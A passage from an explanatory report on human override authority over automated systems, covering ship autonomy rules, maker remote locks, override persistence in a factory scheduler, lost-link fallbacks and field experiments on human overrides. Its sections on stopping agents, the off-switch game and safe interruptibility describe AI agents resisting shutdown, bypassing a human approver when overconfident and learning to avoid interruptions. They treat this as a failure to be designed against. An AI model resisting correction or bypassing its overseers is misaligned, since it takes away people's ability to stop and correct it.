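The code also allows navigation software to draft a voyage plan, but not to use or change it without the master's approval. If a bracket plant followed this rule, its scheduler could propose any number of rearrangements, but a planner would have to approve each one before it took effect. That would be slow for a plant that replans every few minutes, whereas a ship changes its route less often and can sink if the route is bad.

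A ship's owner can't simply overrule the master when a customer is in a hurry. Under the IMO code, companies are to maintain the master's overriding authority, a long-established principle that the master makes the final decisions on safety and pollution. Few factories have an equivalent. A shift supervisor may have the legal right to stop a line to protect people but still have to explain the lost output to the manager who writes the supervisor's appraisal.

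Under the code, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system, and people who take over should have ample time to understand what is happening. These aims can conflict when the master is in a remote centre, because he or she may be able to override the system at once without knowing why the ship has just turned. A master on the bridge may already know from looking out of the window. To address this, the code requires that remote operators have information that keeps them aware of the situation before they need to act. Keeping them aware is harder if one centre controls several ships. For example, the code notes that if a centre is approved to control one ship, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval.

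If intruders compromise the remote centre's security, a separate mechanism should cut off its communications and commands. Another location, possibly the ship itself, can then take control, or the ship can enter a fallback state that its designers chose in advance. The risk of intrusion is a good reason not to make a remote holder's authority absolute, since a ship that always obeyed the remote centre would also obey whoever broke into it.

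For now the code is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version to be in force. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* lists the committee's December 2026 session as the next step. Until the code becomes binding, the country where a ship is registered decides how strictly to apply it.

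### The maker's override

An equipment maker may be able to stop a machine long after selling it. Remote access is useful for repairs and security updates, and most owners want it. It becomes a problem when the owner doesn't know that the same connection can disable the machine, or has no way to refuse.

This power was used during the war in Ukraine. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN relied on an unnamed contact and did not establish whether the dealer or the maker sent the command.

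Few people would object to that use, but the driver could do nothing about it, and the maker could just as easily use the lock against a lawful owner who had fallen behind on a payment or disagreed with the maker about repairs. An attacker who gained access to the maker's systems might lock out thousands of owners at once, and a foreign government could order a maker to use the lock. In each of these cases, someone outside the plant could override the system, and the plant's manager couldn't reverse it.

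The Machinery Regulation covers part of this. A remote device that communicates with a machine must not create a hazardous situation. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and makers must enable a log of interventions and safety software versions that covers five years after each upload. Authorities can ask for that log to check whether the machine complies. These records are useful after an intervention, but the provisions don't require the maker to get the owner's consent before switching off a machine that is safely stationary.

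An owner has to get that protection by contract and by design. The purchase agreement can list every remote command the maker is able to send. The plant can keep the service link closed until a technician opens it for a specific repair. It can also test whether the robots still work with the link disconnected, preferably before placing a large order. If the maker refuses this test, that suggests it may keep some control over the machines after the sale.

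### Stopping the model behind the agent

Where a plant uses agents built on language models, someone must also be able to stop the model. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft published a draft code for its in-house AI in September 2026. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around its rules.

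Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a related position in October. He wants companies to treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control, and he wants an authorised person to always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

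Both positions are sensible, but a plant still has to decide who is "authorised". The term could mean the planner who gave the agent its task, the plant's IT department or the company that hosts the model. It should include someone who is available overnight. The draft code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it published it. The control that stops an agent should therefore work like an emergency stop on a press, cutting off the agent's access to the scheduler and the fleet manager whether or not the model cooperates.

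Stopping a model mid-task can also leave the task half done. Suppose a planner stops an agent that has taken job A off its press but not yet given it a place on the night shift. Job A now has no machine, and the robots are still carrying out the transport orders that the agent sent a minute ago. The scheduler could avoid leaving a job without a machine by treating each rearrangement as a single change that takes effect completely or not at all. The planner needs to send the fleet manager a separate command to stop the robots.

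### One override holder or several?

The case for giving only one person the authority to override the system is strongest for the plan. Two managers who can each reverse the other's decisions may do so repeatedly. If a reversal required an hour of tool changes, it would delay the robot cell as much as an hour spent waiting for a decision. Giving one person the authority also makes it clear who decided that job A's customer should wait, and whom that customer can call.

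However, a single person with override authority can be absent, mistaken or under pressure, and these weaknesses matter more when the override is a stop. Suppose two people watch a cell, and each independently notices a real danger 90% of the time. They miss 1% of dangers if either can stop the cell, but 19% if both must agree.

Restarting reverses the argument. Suppose a person is still inside the cell, and each of the two watchers has a 2% chance of wrongly believing that it is empty. If either can restart the cell, the chance of a dangerous restart is about 4%. If both must agree, it falls to 0.04%, or one in 2,500. In general, if $n$ people each make a given mistake with probability $p$, independently of one another, then

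$$P(\text{at least one makes it}) = 1 - (1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{all make it}) = p^n$$

A plant should therefore let any one person stop a machine, and consider requiring two people to approve restarting a machine that people have been inside. The figures depend heavily on the two people checking independently. If both rely on the same camera and it doesn't show the corner where someone is kneeling, both will miss that person and the second approval will add almost nothing, so one of them should walk over and look.

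Letting more people stop the robots also leads to more needless stops. If each person stops a press unnecessarily once in 100 shifts, six people will do so about six times. This does little harm when it affects only one press, but the harm and the risk of misuse both grow with the number of machines a stop affects. Everybody in the hall, including visitors, can safely have access to the red button on a single press. Fewer people should be able to halt every robot on the site, and that command should require a stronger login, because anyone who stole the login could shut down the plant from another country.

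## Does an override hold once it is given, and does it help?

Anyone with the right login can enter an override, but the machines may have stopped following it an hour later. The production manager in the bracket plant can have full authority over the plan, give a clear command and still find the robot cell running the wrong job, even though nobody disobeyed the command or broke into the system.

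### How the robot cell loses an override

In the example cell with jobs A, B and C and a rush job of weight 10, hour 0 is six in the morning. The scheduler has put the rush job first, so A, B and C are each 3 hours late, for a weighted lateness of 9. Then A's customer calls to say its line will stop if the parts aren't ready by ten.

1. At 5:40 the production manager drags job A to the front of the queue. The rush job will now finish 4 hours late, and the weighted lateness rises to 46. The manager accepts this, because the formula leaves out the cost of a stopped line.
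2. At 5:50 a mobile robot reports a low battery, and the scheduler recomputes the plan. The manager changed the order of the jobs but not the weights, due dates or rules that the scheduler calculates from. With those inputs, putting the rush job first still wins by 9 to 46, so the scheduler moves it back.
3. At 6:00 the cell starts the rush job, which it cannot interrupt.
4. At 9:00 the cell starts A. The parts are ready at 13:00, three hours after the customer needed them.

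Every component worked as intended. To make the override last, the manager has to change something that the scheduler reads each time it plans. Raising A's weight to 14 would be enough (13 would not), but another rush job could outweigh that too, so a rule that A runs first is safer.

The rule should expire when A starts rather than at a set time. If it expires at 6:00 and a tool change delays the start by ten minutes, a recalculation at 6:05 puts the rush job first again.

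A rule that never expires can do the same kind of harm as a forgotten BACnet command. Suppose the manager writes that this customer's jobs always go first, then forgets the rule. A week later the same four jobs arrive, except that A isn't due until hour 15. The cell could run the rush job, B, C and A in that order and finish them all on time. Under the forgotten rule A goes first, so the rush job is 4 hours late and B and C are each 3 hours late.

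An override can also reach one layer and miss another. By 5:40 the robots may already have filled the cell's intake with blanks for the rush job. The schedule then shows A first, but A can't start until something removes those blanks. The opposite happens when a technician sends a robot away by hand and the fleet manager assigns its delivery to the next free robot, which drives into the same aisle. The screen should report an override as complete only after every affected layer has confirmed it.

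Even a stop that works perfectly affects the neighbouring machines. Suppose a press feeds the cell 60 parts an hour, and a packing station takes 60 an hour from it. The cell's intake has room for 40 parts and holds 10, and 20 finished parts wait at its output. If someone stops the cell for an hour, the packing station runs out of parts after 20 minutes and the press runs out of space after 30. When the cell restarts at its usual speed, the intake stays full and the output stays empty, so another stop would halt both neighbours immediately. At 75 parts an hour, the cell would need two hours to get the intake back to 10.

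### Why an optimiser would accept correction

A scheduler that drops the manager's change has no representation of the manager. An agent that plans several steps ahead and can affect its own controls may avoid being stopped, even without a survival instinct. If a stop would prevent it from reaching its goal, a plan that avoids the stop scores higher. In experiments, some language models have resisted being shut down.

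In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

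Suppose an agent in the bracket plant wants to rearrange tonight's plan. It estimates that the change is worth +10 to the plant with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, perhaps because it can't tell whether a customer would tolerate a delay. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

Now suppose the agent waits for a planner who always judges correctly. The planner approves the good change and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth

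$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

The agent gains 4 by waiting, because the planner's veto removes exactly the outcomes the agent also wants to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Real planners make mistakes. If the planner blocks a share $f$ of good changes and lets through a share $m$ of bad ones, waiting is worth $8(1-f) - 4m$. When both error rates equal $e$, this becomes $8 - 12e$, which exceeds 4 only if $e$ is below one third.

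| Planner | Good changes blocked | Bad changes let through | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Wrong one time in ten | 10% | 10% | 6.8 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Blocks everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Consulting a planner who approves everything is worse than acting at once, because the planner changes nothing and the wait makes the result worse. If waiting lowers the value of the result by 1, consulting the planner is worthwhile only if the planner's error rate is below a quarter. If waiting lowers it by 4, even a perfect planner isn't worth consulting.

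For an agent whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. $P(C)$ is the chance that the human overturns what the agent would have chosen alone. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if the human's decisions were random. The first term offsets this loss when the agent is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad.

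### Where the argument breaks

The result depends on the agent's confidence matching its real accuracy. Suppose the agent in the plant estimates a 0.99 chance of success when the real chance is 0.8. By its estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a planner who errs 5% of the time is worth about 9.4, so it bypasses the planner. At the real odds, acting is worth only 4 and waiting is worth 7.4, so the agent's overconfidence removes the planner's check when that check would have helped.

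Designers can't solve this problem by making the agent uncertain about everything. If the agent puts the chance of success at 0.5 and the planner's error rate at 0.4, it will calculate that dropping the change is best, although the change is worth 4 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from, as a scheduler with dozens of machines would.

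A sensible agent should also sometimes ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. However, the same reasoning lets an agent treat a trained operator like the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reduces the decision to obey to the agent's confidence in its own judgment and in the human's. In a plant, both estimates would come from the software that the operator is trying to correct.

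A wrong estimate of the person does similar damage. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that an agent with mistaken starting beliefs about a human's values or rationality can resist correction, even inside the framework meant to prevent such resistance. It also raises a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge: the human in their game is the only source of information. If the agent could learn the customer's stock level from a database, it might do better to disable the switch, look it up and decide for itself.

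The premises also exclude most schedulers in use today. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates them, the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. A scheduler that minimises weighted lateness treats its weights as exact, so when the manager drags job A forward, the scheduler doesn't infer that the weight on A was too low. The software could at least show a prompt such as "Is A's customer more urgent than its weight suggests?", which would treat the override as evidence and correct the weight.

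The off-switch game is best read as an argument for designing agents that are unsure of their goals. It doesn't show that any particular agent is unsure in the right way.

### Robots that learn from being stopped

A robot that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to carry boxes and the person shut it down only to keep it dry.

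Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own behaviour rather than as part of its environment. They call a robot safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually behaves as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether a robot meets this standard depends on how it learns. Suppose a robot enters an aisle where driving on to the shelf is worth 10 and halting is worth 2, and people halt it half the time. Q-learning, a standard method, values the aisle at 10, the value of the best next action. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually took next, including forced halts, so its value averages 6. If another aisle is worth 7, a robot using Sarsa learns to avoid the aisle where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. They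 fix Sarsa by having it learn from the action the robot would have chosen itself.

One of those conditions is that the robot must ignore some presses of the button at first, with the chance of obeying rising towards certainty. Otherwise, it might never learn what lies beyond the point where people stop it. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot still ignores one press in ten after 100 visits to the same spot, although designers can choose a smaller share. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop, but a plant could do this part of the training in simulation or use a separate, less urgent interruption for it.

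The proofs also assume that the robot's rewards are correct and that it can keep exploring. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the property extends easily to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour without first estimating the value of each action. Their standard also has a drawback when a stop is predictable. If maintenance shuts the cell every night at two, a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it may start a delivery at 1:58. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

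*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learning agents and notes that installing a kill switch is the easy part. A hard-wired stop will halt a robot whatever it has learned, but the robot can learn to avoid people who might press it. In a fleet, robots stuck behind a halted one may also learn to avoid the aisle where it stopped.

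### The person who has to take over

The planner's error rate is fixed in the off-switch game, but automation can raise it in a plant. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft that researchers still cite when discussing designs that rely on a person stepping in.

Bainbridge begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched for years may have no more skill than a beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong, and the task then requires more skill than usual.

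Watching an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate. If a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more variables, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

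At the bracket plant, a planner who spent ten years building schedules by hand may notice that a plan allows twenty minutes for a tool change that takes an hour. A successor who has approved forty plans a shift and rejected one a month may miss it. Both formally hold the same veto, but the successor's review is worth little more than no review.

Bainbridge suggests that operators practice on the real controls for a short time each shift or, if that isn't possible, in a simulator. The plant could have planners build one schedule a week by hand and compare it with the software's. It could also occasionally add a known bad plan to the approval queue to measure directly how often planners miss one. Bainbridge adds that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper draws on earlier research and examples and doesn't measure how quickly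 a planner's judgment declines.

### What field experiments found

Several companies, mostly in retail, have run randomized tests of human overrides. The tests involved decisions about stock, prices and boxes, not robot cells, but they compared similar decisions with and without the human change, which is the comparison a plant manager would want.

In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, a seller of car parts used software that recommended removing slow-selling products from particular shops. Merchants could overrule it and keep a product on the shelf. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the shops and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature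 and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which car models are about to need it.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain let merchants intervene at a different point, by changing the demand forecast that went into the inventory software. The software then worked out the stock as usual. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profitability by 4.92% on average over automation alone. The two experiments tested different decisions, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that people should correct inputs and leave outputs alone. The robot cell gives an independent reason to do so, since a changed input survives the next recalculation.

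Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in the study's *Web Appendix*, also work out when a change to a forecast adds knowledge and when it adds error. If a forecast is 20 units too high, a merchant who cuts it by anything up to 40 units brings it closer to the truth. A cut of 50 overshoots, and any increase makes it worse. Over many forecasts, let $\varepsilon$ be the software's error and $\eta$ the merchant's change. The spread of the final error is

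$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

Every set of changes adds variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$, so it reduces the spread only if its covariance with the software's errors is below $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$. A merchant who knows something true can therefore still make forecasts worse by reacting to it too strongly. In the experiment, the changes added a variance of about 2,361, and the covariance was about −2,065. Twice the covariance more than offset the added variance, and the spread fell by about 1,768.

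The gains were very uneven. Across 17,476 products, the merchants cut the average squared error for growing products from about 6.0 to 2.4 but barely changed it for established ones. The tenth of products with the highest gross margin produced about two thirds of the net profit gain. The merchants' changes reduced profit in some lower-margin groups. The company could have earned slightly more by asking its merchants to review far fewer products.

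### Blocking the bad overrides

The online fashion retailer Zalando tried to identify bad overrides in advance. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger discount that applies in every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked these overrides by the profit margin the software predicted at each price. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

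Their first experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries for 15 days, all from the half of overrides with the worst predictions. In a random group of product clusters, the company blocked the managers' discounts without telling them. Prices rose by 30%, sales fell by 65%, and profit rose by 237%. The profit percentage looks so large partly because the discounts had made some of these products lose money. The profit gain was 58% smaller among the overrides with the better predictions.

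The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of quality. Revenue from the products that managers had discounted fell by 38%, but profit from them showed no statistically significant change. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking overrides therefore discarded good decisions along with bad ones, and the ranking separated the two fairly well.

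A plant could copy this by having the scheduler prompt for a reason when it predicts that an override will cause a large loss. The scheduler should not refuse outright, because its ranking uses only the information already in the software. When A's customer phones about a line that will stop at ten, the override looks far worse by the formula, 46 against 9, because the formula leaves out what the manager learned from the call.

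Other evidence suggests that pressure can lead to bad overrides. Goodwin and De Baets's *Forecast value added in demand planning* combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to do harm, while large downward ones usually helped. Using data from a large retailer, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers improved forecasts when history was short or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned. For example, a planner whose largest customer has just complained has new information but also a motive to exaggerate it.

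### Overrides on the warehouse floor

Warehouse packing is closer to the work of a robot cell. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, whose software prescribes a box for each order and the sequence for packing it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower. Some saw a better solution than the software's. Others couldn't make the items fit as prescribed, or didn't want to try, and took a larger box.

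Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand rather than forbidding the moves. In a randomised experiment, the share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The experiment measures the value of anticipating overrides, not of the overrides themselves. It also suggests that frequent overrides of the same kind are a sign of a fault in the system. If planners in the bracket plant keep adding forty minutes to one tool change, someone should correct the scheduler's figure.

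Amazon appears to be taking a stricter approach. In 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents about software that decides where warehouse staff should work. The software rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). At that rate, it recalculates about 160 times in an eight-hour shift, and after a manager moves someone by hand, any recalculation could recommend moving that person back.

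Managers repeatedly worked around the recommendations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, describes a manager who asked staff to switch off enforcement immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager switched it off within minutes. Managers complained that the software overreacted to short dips in package volume and moved people away from urgent work. One asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy colleague was far better at a physical task than a small woman of 67.

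According to Amazon's documents, enforcement was the goal for 2026, and without it the company couldn't measure the software's accuracy. A spokesperson replied that the report's central premise was wrong, that the tests involved a small number of sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that stricter controls are coming. None of these accounts gives results showing whether the managers' overrides helped.

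Amazon has a point about measurement, but full enforcement would reverse the problem, because the company would never see what the managers would have achieved. The retailers' experiments suggest a better way, in which a plant could record each override with its reason, apply a random share of the routine ones, and compare the hours of lateness. The plant should exclude from the test any override whose failure could stop a customer's line, and every stop that protects a person.

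Rare disasters may also barely affect an average. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes automated pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and an error that offered thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. An override that loses a little money in most weeks may still be worth keeping if it lets someone correct a rare but serious error, such as a scheduler reading a due date as the year 2062 and putting an urgent order last.

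## What do the machines do, and whose orders stand, when contact is lost?

An override works only if it reaches the machine. When a communication link fails, the machines carry on with the behaviour their designers gave them and the last orders they received.

Operators can lose contact in several ways. In a loss of view, the operator of a remote truck can still send it commands but can't see where it is. In a loss of command, the picture still arrives but the truck no longer responds. In a delay, the picture and the commands both get through, but late. False data is the hardest to detect because the screen looks normal, as when the video freezes on an empty road.

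The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator, applies the term "lost link" to the failure of either the uplink, which carries commands to a drone, or the downlink, which carries its status back. That seems right, because a pilot who can command a drone but can't see its altitude might send it into a hill, and a pilot who can only watch can do little except warn others.

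Someone has to decide how much delay counts as lost contact, because there is no clear boundary between the two. Suppose a truck travels at 40 km/h and the link adds half a second in each direction. The truck is 5.6 metres beyond where the screen shows it, and it travels another 5.6 metres before a stop command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly.

### The heartbeat and the time-out

A machine usually detects a lost link when it stops receiving the heartbeat, a short signal that the control room sends at regular intervals. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the machine. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the time-out, the machine begins its fallback behaviour, which is what it does by itself without contact.

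A heartbeat signal that travels only towards the machine can't reveal a break in the link back to the control room. In a better design, the truck sends a number and the control room sends it back, so a correct reply shows that both directions work. The reply still doesn't show that anybody is watching, because a computer could send it from an empty room, or that the video is live. A clock reading inside each video frame would help operators notice a frozen image.

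Choosing the time-out involves a trade-off. If it is too short, a few lost messages will stop a truck whose link is working. If it is too long, the truck keeps moving without supervision. For a truck travelling at speed $v$, with time-out $T$ and braking $a$, the distance it covers after the link fails is at most

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the truck travels 22 metres during a two-second time-out. Braking at 2 m/s² takes another 31 metres, so it stops about 53 metres after the link fails.

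Suppose heartbeats come every half second and each is lost independently with probability $p = 0.05$. If $k$ missed heartbeats in a row trigger a stop, a truck with a working link makes about $7{,}200\,(1-p)\,p^k$ false stops an hour.

| Time-out | Missed heartbeats in a row | False stops for one truck | Distance after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 | 17 an hour | 42 m |
| 2 s | 4 | One every 23 hours | 53 m |
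| 3 s | 6 | One every 13 months | 64 m |

With a two-second time-out, a fleet of 30 trucks would still make more than one false stop an hour. Extending the time-out to three seconds nearly eliminates false stops but adds 11 metres to the stopping distance. Lowering the speed reduces that distance more than shortening the time-out does. At 20 km/h, a truck with a three-second time-out stops within about 24 metres, so a site could reasonably set a lower speed limit where radio coverage is poor.

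The false-stop figures are probably too optimistic for the longer time-outs. Radio losses come in bursts, for example when a truck drives behind a wall of rock, and a burst can easily last longer than three seconds. Engineers should therefore measure how long real gaps last on the site before they set the time-out. They also need to know what protects people during those 53 metres, because an autonomous truck still has its own obstacle sensors but a remotely driven one may have nothing.

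Warehouse robots that follow VDA's specification use a related signal. Each robot leaves a "last will" message with the server that relays messages between robots and the fleet manager. If the robot disconnects unexpectedly, the server sends that message to the fleet manager. VDA warns against using this channel to check a robot's health, since a robot with a jammed wheel can still have a working connection.

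### What a machine can do by itself

| Fallback behaviour | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Warehouse robots, robot arms, haul trucks on private roads | The machine may block the way, and somebody has to recover it |
| Hold position or the current setting | Hovering drones, valves, ships with thrusters | The battery or fuel runs out |
| Finish the current task | A robot partway through a weld or lowering a heavy part | Conditions around the machine may change before it finishes |
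| Continue the last plan | Aircraft and ships in transit | The plan gets older with every hour |
| Return | Small drones, inspection robots in tunnels | The way back may be blocked or too long |
| Move to a safe state | Chemical reactors, spacecraft | Designers must have identified a state that is safe in those conditions |

Designers can chain these behaviours. A delivery drone might hover for a minute in case the link recovers, then return, landing at a prepared site if its battery can't cover the whole distance. A robot arm that holds a heavy casting above a fixture should probably lower it before stopping, as long as nobody is in the cell. If someone breaks the light beam during that movement, the safety layer still stops the arm, because that layer works without the link.

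The right behaviour can also depend on where the machine is. A mobile robot can stop in the middle of a wide aisle, but if it is in a fire doorway, it should move clear before stopping. The fleet manager can't tell it where to stop after the link fails, so its onboard map needs to include the places where it must not stop.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping is a natural default and usually right for a machine that is alone, but it can endanger others on a public road. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a remotely driven vehicle loses its link and brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. The researchers took about 186,000 starting situations from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street, each with the real speeds of two vehicles and the gap between them. They varied the following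 driver's reaction time and how hard the remotely driven vehicle braked.

The table shows how often the following car hit the vehicle in front. The ranges come from two models of the following driver, one in which the driver brakes at a constant rate after reacting and one in which the driver adjusts to the gap.

| Reaction time | Firm braking in front (3.41 m/s²) | Moderate braking in front (half as hard) |
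|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes at its full 3.41 m/s², a following driver with the same brakes and a two-second reaction time needs a gap of about 28 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes half as hard, about 7 metres is enough. The following driver can't see a lost radio link, unlike a red light or a child in the road, and so gets no warning.

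These percentages are shares of the starting situations, so they are weak evidence of how many crashes would happen in real traffic. Brettin and colleagues did not model how often links fail or how often another car follows closely behind. Many of their starting situations are successive frames of the same two cars. The simulated vehicles also couldn't steer. The study does show that a lost link and a car close behind can be enough to cause a crash.

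Braking more gently moves part of the danger to the front of the vehicle, because it travels further without a driver. Brettin and colleagues discuss a partial remedy from the Technical University of Munich called the free corridor. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed, and the operator must keep that path clear while driving. A long corridor forces the operator to drive slowly, but shortening it means braking hard again. Ordinary driver-assistance functions can't take over when the link fails, because they require a driver to supervise them.

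The same results are fairly reassuring for a fleet of warehouse robots. A robot that detects the one in front within half a second is in the top row of the table, and it drives far more slowly than a car. Stopping is riskier where people drive forklifts among the robots.

Stopping everything can be dangerous in a continuous process, because some equipment must keep running for safety. Suppose a chemical reactor generates its own heat, and its contents would warm by 2°C a minute without cooling. If they begin to decompose at 60°C above the normal temperature, a control system that stopped everything when the link was lost, including the cooling pump, would leave half an hour to prevent a runaway reaction. The fallback should shut off the feed and keep the cooling on. If the reactor's local controllers are working properly, it may be safer still to let them hold the last temperature setting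 for a while, since shutting down and restarting have their own risks.

### A ladder of fallbacks

A single fallback behaviour can fail, so designers may arrange several in a fixed order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a ladder for a robot whose safety checks have rejected every action it was considering:

1. The robot makes a safe stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance.
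2. It recovers by backing up along its recent path to the last position where it had a permissible action.
3. It replans with a larger set of candidate actions and a shorter time horizon.
4. It escalates by asking a person to take over remotely.

The robot works through these steps until one succeeds. Zhong and colleagues, who work at a Chinese robotics company, designed the sequence for a robot that runs out of safe options. Its last step is to ask a remote operator for help, which the robot can't do once the connection is lost. For lost contact, the sequence therefore needs a different ending, such as staying stopped with warning lights on until somebody arrives. The sequence also starts with braking, which may be the wrong first step on a busy street.

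Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot reaches each step, as well as its collision rate, because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time. Suppose two fleets each finish a year without a collision, but one made 20 emergency stops and the other made 9,000, and somebody had to walk out and restart the robot after each stop. If doing so has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring that person each time, the expected number of injuries is 0.002 for the first fleet and 0.9 for the second.

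Recovering stopped machines is hazardous. WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021) describes two trucks at an Australian mine that stopped correctly after losing communications, then drove forward as operators tried to board them. When false stops are frequent, staff are also tempted to lengthen the time-out or switch it off. A rise in the number of stops can be a sign that a site's radio coverage is getting worse, before a longer failure occurs.

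### Drones, trucks, ships and spacecraft

Drones that can't hover can't stop in the air, so the rules for larger drones aim to make their behaviour predictable. The FAA requires the pilot to program a lost-link procedure in advance and tie it to the flight plan. At a minimum, the procedure should cover the route, the points where the aircraft will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft. Air traffic controllers look up the procedure and clear the way for the drone to follow it.

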